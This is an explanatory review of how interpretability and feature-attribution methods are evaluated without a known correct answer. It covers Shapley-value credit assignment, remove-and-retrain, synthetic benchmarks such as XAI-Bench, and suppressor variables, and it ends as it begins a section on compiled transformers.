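# Testing interpretability methods without a known correct answer, and the benchmarks built to supply one

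## What a known correct answer is, and why trained networks do not come with one

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. A network takes in numbers that represent an image, a sentence or a row of a table, and computes an output through many layers. Each layer multiplies and adds its inputs using numbers called weights, then applies a simple nonlinear step. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs match a large set of examples. People therefore choose how a network learns but not what it learns, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes in its opening. An engineer can print every weight and still not know what rule the weights together implement.

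An interpretability method takes a trained network and returns a claim about why or how it produces its outputs. A known correct answer, or ground truth, is the correct explanation, available independently of the method under test. A doctor can check a quick blood test against a biopsy, but researchers usually have no ground truth for checking an explanation of a trained network. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on networks that process graphs, compared collecting the true explanation of a prediction to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about". Researchers had complained about the lack of ground truth in workshops and papers since about 2016.

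### What the methods make claims about

Methods differ in what they claim, and a known answer has to match the claim.

Attribution methods score each input, such as a pixel, word or table column, by how much it contributed to a network's output. The known correct answer for these scores is a list of the inputs that the network actually used.

Other methods use the network's internal computations. At any internal point, the network computes a list of *d* numbers for each input, called its activation at that point, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with *d* dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents there, such as the text being in French. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in this space that both predicts the property and causally affects how it shows up in the network's behaviour. Researchers usually treat a feature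 as a direction. The activation is then roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and projecting the activation onto a direction gives roughly that feature's strength.

Feature directions need not line up with single neurons (the individual entries in the list), and there may be more features than entries, an arrangement called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks, where the feature directions formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. In the triangle, three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is on at strength 1 and the others are off, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −½. That error disappears if the next step sets negative numbers to zero. If two features are on at once, each reads ½ instead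 of 1, so the scheme works well only when features are rarely on together. Whether large language models do the same is less certain. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in those models as a hypothesis, partly because its usual symptom, neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons.

The best-known tool for making claims about features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A researcher would need the true list of directions to check a sparse autoencoder against a known answer.

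Researchers use circuit methods to look for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. A component may be a whole layer, a neuron or, in the transformer networks behind current language models, an attention head, which moves information from one word's position to another's. The usual evidence for a proposed circuit is that the network still performs the task when the researcher switches everything else off. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the network computes. The known correct answer for a circuit would be something like a wiring diagram.

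### Two inputs that are always equal

A very small model shows why none of these answers comes with a trained network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and they are equal in every training example. The label is their common value. For example, x1 could mean "taller than average, measured in centimetres" and x2 the same thing measured in inches. The model's output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, where the weights w1 and w2 are learned in training.

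Since x1 and x2 are always the same number x, the model outputs (w1 + w2)·x on the data, which is correct whenever the weights sum to 1. The model may therefore compute x1, with weights (1, 0), x2, with weights (0, 1), the average of the two, or even 3·x1 − 2·x2. The claim "x2 matters" is false of the model that computes x1 and true of the model that computes x2, while the averaging model uses x2 for half of its output. More data of the same sort will not distinguish these models, because they agree on every example that can occur. They differ on the input (1, 0), where they output 1, 0, ½ and 3 respectively, but that input never occurs and has no correct label.

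The claim is still either true or false, because anyone can read off two weights. A large network comes with no translation of its billions of weights into a claim that a person can understand, and the interpretability method is supposed to produce that translation.

Something other than the data has to pick the weights. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, compared two standard ways of fitting a linear model to two identical inputs. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, splits the weight equally. Lasso regression, which penalises their absolute sizes, puts all of it on one input. The predictions are identical. (Strictly, the lasso penalty is the same for every split into non-negative weights, so which input wins depends on the fitting software.)

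A person's expectation is no better a guide than the data. A doctor asked which input matters would say "height", or perhaps "centimetres", but neither answer contains any information about w1 and w2. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. Asking annotators to mark the "right" words in advance fails in a similar way, because the marks record what a model should use, and models that make mistakes need explaining too. People can judge how convincing an explanation is, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, and they insist on separating this from faithfulness.

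### Removing a part to see what changes

When a network is too large to read, researchers change parts of its calculation and observe the effect. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Suppose the small model first copies x1 into an internal unit h1 and x2 into a unit h2, then computes its output from those. On the input (1, 1), setting h2 to zero leaves the x1 model's output at 1 but drops the x2 model's to 0 and the averaging model's to ½, which distinguishes the three models. On the input (0, 0), the same ablation changes nothing in any of the models because h2 was already zero, and a careless researcher would conclude that h2 is unused in all of them.

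An interchange intervention is an ablation that replaces a component's activation with the one it would have had on a second, chosen input. If the model runs on (0, 0) but h2 takes the value it has on (1, 1), the x1 model still outputs 0, the x2 model now outputs 1, and the averaging model outputs ½. This tests a more specific claim than zeroing does. If h2 alone carries the label, the output should become the second input's label, and the researcher can write down that prediction before the run. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same operation in a language model, in which one patches activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. The swap reveals only components that differ between the two prompts, so it misses those that carry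 what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

The drawback is that the researcher learns about the model from a state, with h1 at 0 and h2 at 1, that never arose in training. Attribution methods have the same problem when they remove an input. Many of them use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that gives each input's average effect on the expected output when the inputs are revealed one at a time, in every possible order. The formula does not specify what to assume about the inputs not yet revealed.

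Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, worked this through for the model that computes x1, with 0 and 1 equally common. For the input (1, 1), the expected output is ½ before either feature is revealed. If x2 is then revealed to be 1 and we infer x1 from it, as the data allow, x1 must also be 1, and the expected output rises to 1. So x2 gets a credit of ½ when it is revealed first and 0 when it is revealed after x1, for an average of ¼. If we instead draw x1 independently of x2, the expected output stays at ½, and x2 gets no credit in either order. The same arithmetic applies to the other two models.

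| Model computes | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, 0) | Credit to x1 and x2, missing input drawn independently | Credit to x1 and x2, missing input inferred from the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| the average | 1 | ½ | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

Inferring the missing input means evaluating the three models only on inputs that occur in the data. Their outputs are identical there, so their credits in the right-hand column are identical too. Drawing the missing input independently gives the models different credits because it evaluates them on inputs that never occur. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent draws are correct because a program's inputs cause its output, however the things they measure are related in the world. Other researchers object to scoring a model on impossible inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature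 Attribution* (2026), the two procedures agree only when the inputs are independent, and inputs are usually dependent in practice.

### An answer about the data and an answer about the model

The two columns of credits correspond to different questions, one about the data and one about the model. A known answer about the data tells us which inputs carry information about the label. In the small example both inputs do, whatever the weights. To have a known answer about the model, we need to know which inputs or components it uses, and that depends only on the weights.

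*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that explaining the model and explaining the data can each be the right goal. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a model on peer-to-peer loans, then reset each applicant's highest-scoring inputs to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the scores came from independent draws than when they came from the inferring method, which had given credit to inputs that the model ignored. They also trained a model to predict death within five years from four measurements that did not include body mass index. The inferring method still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with those measurements.

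Their experiment on genes, which had a known answer, gave the opposite result. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes out of 1,000 at random, and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by each method. Inferring the missing inputs recovered more of the 40 than drawing them independently. But the 40 genes are the correct answer about the data, not about the model. Lasso tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest, so a method that spreads credit to the dropped genes does better on this test by crediting genes the model doesn't use. When the team replaced lasso with a fitting procedure that shares weight among correlated genes, the same independent-draw method recovered more true genes than before.

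Neural networks can depart from the answer implied by the data in the same way. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. They then fitted simple decoders to the networks' activations to recover each property. Colour could be recovered almost perfectly, but shape much less well, and in some layers less well than before training. When shape and texture were the redundant pair, shape was easier to recover. Recovering a property shows that a network represents it, which is weaker than showing that its output depends on it, but such uneven results are hard to reconcile with the network using both properties equally. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) ran a similar test on three types of network and again found that they favoured some cues over others that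 were equally predictive. On photographs of faces, the networks generally favoured ethnicity over gender, and gender over age.

A researcher who plants a clue in artificial data knows the clue is there but not yet whether the network relies on it. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, raises this doubt about true explanations in general, because it is not always clear that the model used them to reach its decision.

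### Model, method or judge

When an explanation looks wrong, the model may really work in an odd way, the method may misreport how it works, or the judge may have expected the wrong thing. Suppose a method reports that the height model relies on inches, and the doctor finds this absurd. The report would look the same in any of three cases. The weights may be (0, 1), in which case the report is correct. They may be (1, 0), in which case the method has credited an input the model does not use. Or the doctor may have no basis for preferring centimetres.

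Ewald and colleagues (2024) simulated data in which two nearly identical inputs, X1 and X2, had nothing to do with the label. They reported that permutation importance, which shuffles one input and measures how much worse the predictions get, wrongly gave both inputs credit. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) traced the result to the fitted model, which contained the term 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2. This term is close to zero on the original data, but shuffling X1 breaks the match between the inputs, so the term no longer cancels and the predictions get worse. Permutation importance therefore correctly showed that the model depended on X1, and its result looked wrong only when compared with how the data were generated.

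Judges also make mistakes about internal features. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which people named what certain directions inside the language model BERT stood for, based on the examples that activated each direction most strongly. The names changed dramatically depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

Researchers have drawn four conclusions from this. Some make networks whose workings are fixed in advance, for instance by compiling a program into the weights, and take a method's score on them as real evidence about the method. Sceptics answer that such networks may resemble trained ones so little that we would still have to show that the score carries over. Others doubt that there is one correct explanation to find, since several proofs show that explanations are not unique, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic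 Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) notes that nobody has a precise notion of a valid interpretation. A fourth group would judge a method by whether its explanations help anyone to predict, repair or control the network.

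## The complaint before 2019, and the first tests with the answer built into the data

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) asked how to check an explanation, slightly before workshops made the question familiar. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had raised it before. They studied heatmaps, which show an image's attribution scores as colours laid over the picture. People can find a heatmap convincing when they look at it, but Samek and colleagues pointed out that a correct one doesn't have to match human intuition or the outline of the object, because a classifier may rely on the background, or on the absence of a pen stroke that would have turned a 3 into an 8.

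### What the early papers complained about

Two well-known papers from the following years made a broader complaint. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a workshop paper that he later revised, objected that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. Some researchers used the word for models that a person could work through by hand, some for models whose every part had an intuitive meaning, and some for explanations that a separate procedure adds after training. Lipton uses "ground truth" for the labels that score a prediction, or for explanations that people gave of their own decisions, not for the workings of a model. He raised the problem of checking explanations when he discussed European rules that would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. He called it an open question how anyone could show such an explanation to be "correct and not merely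 appeasing". He worried that researchers who tuned explanations to satisfy people would end up, deliberately or not, with misleading ones. He compared this to college admissions, where talk of an applicant's "leadership" often disguises discrimination.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation. At the application-grounded level, real users, such as doctors diagnosing patients, do their job with the explanations, and the researcher measures whether they do it better. At the human-grounded level, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input. At the functionally-grounded level, there are no human participants, and a formal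 score such as sparsity is used as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which scores are good proxies.

None of these levels compares an explanation with a correct one. Predicting the model's output comes closest, but a false explanation can still give correct predictions. For example, the model from the previous section computes x1, and x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. Someone who believed that it computes x2 would predict its output perfectly on every input in the data. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) treats both papers as responses to a lack of consensus and rigour about what interpretability research was for.

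The narrower complaint, that nobody can check an explanation against the truth, came from people designing attribution methods. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that every empirical test they could think of could not separate faults in the model, faults in the attribution method, and artefacts from altering the data. One such test deletes the pixels with the highest attribution and measures how far the network's score falls, but the score might fall only because the network has never seen such a damaged image. Another measures how much of the attribution lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Their own method, applied to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, highlighted some of the leaf the butterfly sat on, which could be the method's mistake or could mean that the network was using the leaf.

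So they turned to axioms, which are properties that any attribution method ought to have whatever the network. Their axiom of sensitivity requires that if an input differs from a neutral baseline in one feature, and the output differs too, that feature must get some credit. The plain gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly, breaks this rule. Their example is the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit although it moved the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients, the method they proposed, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance:

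credit to input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance, 2, gives x a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

Axioms rule out some wrong answers but don't supply the right one. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit, while a method based on the Shapley value gives x1 and x2 ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these results somewhat subjective. A method can also satisfy the axioms and still do badly on empirical tests, as *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reported of Integrated Gradients.

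By 2019, papers routinely opened with the complaint that ground truth was lacking. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) state in the revised version of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that there is no ground truth, and that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that ground truth is rare because explanations have diverse uses and are subjective. Hooker and colleagues therefore treat the correct answer as unknown, while Yang and colleagues partly doubt that a single correct answer exists.

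### Deleting pixels, with and without retraining

Samek and colleagues offered a workaround in the same paper that raised the question. If a heatmap ranks the regions of an image correctly, then destroying them in order, most relevant first, should make the class score collapse quickly. Writing f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) for the score after k regions are gone, they averaged the drop over all steps and all images:

area over the curve = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

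Suppose that deleting two regions in heatmap A's order lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.6 and then to 0.4, and deleting the same two regions in heatmap B's order lowers it from 1.0 to 0.9 and then to 0.4. The average drop is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.33 for A and (0 + 0.1 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.23 for B.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. They replaced regions of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, up to 100 regions or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and splits it at each layer so that none is lost, beat both gradient heatmaps and deconvolution on all three collections. All five members of the team had also worked on layer-wise relevance propagation. They answered the worry that this biased the test by saying that it did not depend on the method's conservation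 rule. On one collection, the gradient heatmaps did worse than replacing regions in random order, which the team attributed to images unlike those the network had trained on.

The test assumes that a falling score means lost information. Samek and colleagues chose random replacement values because they wanted a region to count as relevant if destroying it in any arbitrary way lowered the score. But a patch of coloured noise also adds something new to the image, which could itself lower the score. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), which adapted the procedure to an older kind of image classifier, had already left open how many pixels to exchange, how to group them and what to put in their place.

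Hooker and colleagues measured how much the replacement pixels themselves affect accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on clean images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained from scratch on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, and the original network had failed because it wasn't trained on images like these.

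Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the pixels a method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the result, and measures how far its accuracy falls. They tried 18 attribution methods and variants on three image collections, which required 540 modified datasets with five networks trained on each. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of deletion. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of the image, a popular way to make heatmaps look cleaner, did not help. Two variants, which average the squared scores or take their variance, did far better than random.

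A ROAR score is weaker evidence about the explained network than it seems, because ROAR tests a different network. If x1 and x2 are always equal and the original model outputs x1, a perfect explanation ranks x1 highest. ROAR deletes x1 and trains a new model, which learns to use x2 and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation gets the lowest possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold until the last of a set of redundant inputs is deleted. They hoped to detect such sets by deleting inputs at several levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. That would show that the data contain a redundant set, but not which of its inputs the original network used.

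ROAR also seems to favour methods that remove whole objects, as the two successful variants tended to do. The others removed pixels scattered over the picture, and a new network can recover what was lost from neighbouring pixels, which carry nearly the same information. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), researchers suspected that two methods were beating theirs on ROAR because of smoother maps. When they smoothed their own map, its result rose to match, although the smoothing had added no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls this a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in a protocol that dozens of papers had by then adopted. The computation needed for retraining has also kept some teams from running ROAR on anything larger than small images.

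(Other researchers took a route that needs no known answer and no deletion. Their sanity checks randomise the network's weights or the training labels and ask whether the heatmap changes, as it should.)

### Early tests with part of the answer known

While the complaint was becoming standard, several papers had a correct answer for at least part of what they tested. The earliest was *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple linear model to the results. One of the paper's tests used models that people can read directly. The team trained a logistic regression and a decision tree to classify reviews of books and DVDs (2,000 of each) as positive or negative, and limited each model to at most 10 words per review. They could then list the words each model used, have each explanation method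 pick 10, and count how many of the model's words it found. LIME found more than 90% on both models and both collections. A greedy method, which removes one influential word at a time, did much worse on the tree than on the regression, because changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's decision.

The known answer in this test is about the model itself, so nobody has to guess whether the model learned it. But the models were small, and a sparse linear explanation naturally fits a sparse logistic regression. The large models people wanted LIME for, such as the forest of 1,000 trees in the same paper, had no such known answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in LIME's fitting procedure.

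The 2016 paper also planted false clues by adding ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. The team trained pairs of random forests until they found pairs with nearly equal validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five percentage points apart. A simulated user, who distrusted any planted word that appeared in an explanation, then had to pick the better forest. LIME's explanations led to the right choice more often than the greedy method's. This test measures whether an explanation reveals that a model relies on a false clue. That is closer to what a worried engineer wants than a list of ten words, although the simulated user knows in advance which words to distrust.

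*Learning to Explain* (2018) built the known answer into the data rather than the model. It introduced L2X, which trains one network to select a few inputs and another to predict the output from those inputs alone. The paper tested L2X on artificial data from four recipes, each of which generates a label from a few of the inputs. In the XOR recipe, the label depends on how two inputs combine, so neither is informative alone. In another, one input acts as a switch that decides which group of other inputs determines the label. Because the recipe determines which inputs matter for each example, the paper could report the median rank each method gave those inputs over 10,000 examples per dataset. On XOR, L2X and two existing methods, DeepLIFT and SHAP, did best. On a dataset named "orange skin", nearly every method was close to perfect.

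These datasets later exposed a fault in L2X. A correct explanation of the switch data should include the switch, but *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) reported that L2X selected it in only 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of cases on three artificial datasets of this kind. The selecting network receives the whole input, including the switch, and can choose the group that the switch points to. The predicting network can then infer the switch's setting from which group it receives, without receiving the switch. Predictions therefore stay accurate even when the explanation omits the switch, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault.

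Been Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built a test for claims about concepts. Their method, TCAV, finds a direction in a network's activations that separates pictures showing a concept, such as stripes, from random pictures. It then reports how often a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a class. For the test, they took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each image. In one dataset the caption always named the right class, while in others a set share of the captions was random. They trained a network on each dataset. A network might learn to use the caption, the picture, or both, and knowing how the dataset was made is not enough to tell which.

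They therefore ran each network on pictures without captions, reasoning that a network that had relied on the caption would do badly, and took the result as an approximate known answer. TCAV's scores agreed closely with it. They also showed heatmaps from the same networks to 50 crowd workers and asked whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the caption is itself a kind of deletion, with the weakness that Hooker and colleagues measured, but a photograph without a caption is far more ordinary than one with 90% of its pixels missing.

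*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, by Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim (2019), introduced BAM, a benchmark that compares how much the same pixels matter to two networks. BAM pastes cut-out objects, such as a dog, into photographs of scenes, such as a bamboo forest, so that each picture has both an object label and a scene label. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, on the same pictures. Nobody knows exactly how much the dog's pixels matter to either network, but they should matter more to the network that names the dog, and a good attribution method should rate them as more important there. Some widely used methods were likely to attribute importance to unimportant features. The comparison is hard to dispute because it doesn't require a full account of what either network does, but for the same reason a method can pass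 it and still be wrong about most of the picture.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) planted words in text, by insertion or replacement, in ways that correlated with the label, and counted how many of them each method ranked at the top. It also included an explainer that searches directly for the ranking with the best score on the usual deletion metrics. This explainer failed to find the planted words when they were replacements, and in some cases when they were insertions. The plain gradient did decently on most kinds of planted word but came near the bottom on most of the deletion metrics. Either the metrics were measuring something other than which words the networks used, or the networks were not using the planted words as expected. This design can't fully separate the two.

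### XAI-Bench and the price of a known answer

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) turned the artificial-data approach into a general tool, XAI-Bench. Many ways of scoring an explanation require the model's average output when some inputs are fixed and the rest are unknown. That average is hard to estimate with real data, because few or no examples share the fixed values. XAI-Bench generates the inputs from a known probability distribution, for instance a bell curve in several dimensions in which every pair of inputs has correlation ρ. A formula then gives the distribution of the unknown inputs given the fixed ones. The benchmark can therefore compute the exact Shapley values of a trained model, which it treats as ground truth.

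They trained a small neural network on data with ρ = 0.5 and evaluated seven methods, one of which assigned random scores, in five ways. The Shapley column is the correlation with the exact values. The faithfulness column is the correlation between a method's scores and the change in output when each input in turn is replaced with a value inferred from the others. Monotonicity measures whether adding inputs in order of score also adds them in order of effect. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the output's response to noise, so lower is better.

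| Method | Exact Shapley values | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | ROAR | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.455 | 0.050 |
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.465 | 0.036 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.432 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.432 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.535 | 0.365 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.329 | 0.126 |
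| Random numbers | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.380 | 0.114 |

The breakDown method agrees least with the exact Shapley values but scores highest on monotonicity, where random numbers score nearly as well. L2X did very well on its own artificial data but agrees with the Shapley values no better than chance. Both results can hold because L2X looks for inputs that carry information about the output, while the Shapley formula divides the output's value among the inputs, so the two have different right answers.

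SHAPR's lead has a similar explanation. SHAP approximates the Shapley value as if the inputs were independent, whereas SHAPR infers missing inputs from the known ones. Liu and colleagues also infer missing inputs when they define the exact values in the main part of their paper, so those values can credit inputs that the model ignores. XAI-Bench also offers the version that assumes independence, along with Chen and colleagues' advice on when to use each. The process that generated the benchmark's data is known, but a user still has to choose what counts as the correct explanation.

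The main advantage of synthetic data is that researchers can vary the correlation between inputs, ρ, while holding everything else fixed, which they can't do with real data. When Liu and colleagues raised ρ, most methods' faithfulness scores fell, with LIME's falling by as much as 90% at ρ = 0.99.

They acknowledged that researchers rarely know the process that generated a real dataset, so the more realistic the data, the less researchers know of the correct answer. As a compromise, they imitated real datasets. For a set of wines with 11 measured properties and a quality score, they drew artificial wines with the same correlations between properties and labelled each according to the most similar real wines. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the artificial properties were on average 0.20 away from the real ones and the quality scores 0.23. They wrote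 that a gap between artificial and real data almost certainly remains, and they recommended the benchmark for developing methods before human trials on real data.

### When the built-in answer is not what the model uses

Realism is only part of the difficulty, because a network need not use the inputs that its data were built around. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Lukas Faber and colleagues, 2021) made this objection for networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. The usual benchmark there plants a small pattern of edges in a larger random graph, trains a network to recognise points in the pattern, and treats the planted edges as the correct explanation. Faber and colleagues described five ways this goes wrong because the network does not use the planted edges. For instance, part of the pattern may be enough to identify it, and a network that has learned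 to look for that part has no reason to use the rest. An explanation method that correctly reports only that part then gets a lower score. They proposed three new benchmarks designed to avoid these problems.

A network may also use more than the recipe counts as relevant. The simplest case appears in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). Let the label y be −1 or 1, let ε be random noise unrelated to y, and let the two inputs be

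x1 = y + ε and x2 = ε.

The input x2 is pure noise and by itself carries no information about the label. Yet the model that computes x1 − x2 is right every time, because subtracting x2 cancels the noise in x1. If y is −1 and ε is 3, the inputs are 2 and 3, and the model outputs −1. Setting x2 to zero changes the output to 2, which has the wrong sign. Without x2, guessing the label from the sign of x1 is right only about 63% of the time if the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor.

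The right score for x2 depends on whether the score should describe the data, in which only x1 contains the label, or the model, which gives both inputs weights of equal size. In the example, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives x1 a credit of 2 and x2 a credit of −3, so the input that is pure noise gets the larger score in absolute value. Stefan Haufe and colleagues had warned in 2014 that such weights mislead people who read brain scans, because a region with a large weight may have nothing to do with the condition under study and only cancel noise elsewhere. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) extended the point to neural networks in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. They found it striking that explanation methods for networks relied on gradients, which neuroimaging researchers considered unsuitable for this reason.

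Rick Wilming, Haufe and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark on this point in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They proposed that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and they generated data in which they knew every such association. Most of the methods they tested could not tell suppressors from informative inputs. Their case is strong where a reader wants to learn about the world, because a doctor who sees a bright patch on a scan will take it for a sign of disease. But the benchmark also penalises methods for being accurate about the model. A method that gave x2 no credit would be wrong about what the model computes, since the model would fail if a faulty sensor stopped reporting x2.

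ROAR's check on artificial data has the same problem. Hooker and colleagues generated 16 inputs as x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, where the label is whether z is positive, a is non-zero only for the first four inputs, and η is noise that all 16 share in proportions d. They called the first four inputs informative and the other twelve uninformative, fitted a linear model, and deleted inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the first informative input was deleted. They concluded that testing without retraining had wrongly rewarded a completely incorrect ranking.

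However, the twelve inputs are suppressors. The best linear model has weights almost exactly proportional to a − d(a·d)/|d|², which is the signal direction with its overlap with the shared noise removed. For the twelve inputs, a is zero but the second term is not (unless a and d happen to be at right angles), so the fitted model uses them to cancel η. Deleting them leaves some of the noise uncancelled and accuracy drops, which correctly reflects how the fitted model uses those inputs. After retraining, a new model cancels the noise with the four inputs that are left. So the test without retraining correctly measured one model's reliance on its inputs, while ROAR correctly measured which inputs a model could do without. The check seemed to favour ROAR because the known answer was about the data rather than the fitted model.

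### The same line of work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use artificial data and still make the assumption that Faber and colleagues attacked. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) tested explanation methods on three artificial datasets of 1,000 examples and four inputs, generated from known non-linear functions. The team fitted ensembles of decision trees to imitate the functions, then scored the explanations of the trees for correctness. The scores are sound only as far as the trees learned the functions as written, and a good fit does not guarantee that, as the models with two equal inputs showed.

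The complaint has also persisted through six years of artificial benchmarks. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) has almost the same title as the 2019 paper by Yang and colleagues, and it cites Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and XAI-Bench.

The clearest progress has been in stating what an artificial benchmark measures. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) ask, for each notion of relevance, exactly when an input is irrelevant. They prove conditions under which the standard notions agree, give counterexamples where those conditions fail, and run simulations with dependent, redundant and hidden inputs. The noise input x2, for example, is irrelevant if relevance means association with the label, but relevant if it means improving a prediction that already has x1. The reverse happens with two equal inputs, where each is associated with the label but neither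 improves a prediction that already has the other. A benchmark that marks x2 as unimportant has therefore adopted one of these notions, and a method designed for another will lose marks for reasons unrelated to its quality.

None of this shows which inputs a particular trained network uses. The datasets in *Explanations Go Linear* supplemented its main evaluation, which used SENECA, a framework that supplies the predictive function itself in readable form. In SENECA, as with LIME's ten-word classifiers in 2016, the function that defines the correct explanation is also the model being explained, so no training step comes between them.

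## Networks compiled or trained to run a known program

A readable function like those in SENECA has no layers or attention heads, so researchers can't use it to test methods that make claims about the inside of a network. They can instead write a short program and use software to convert it into the weights of a neural network, which then runs that program by construction. Because the network learned nothing from data, it can't have settled on some other rule, a problem Faber and colleagues found in graph networks. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compare interpretability research without such networks to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

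### A programming language in the shape of a transformer

A transformer reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds to its values. Attention layers, whose heads move information between positions, alternate with feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), which transform the numbers at each position separately.

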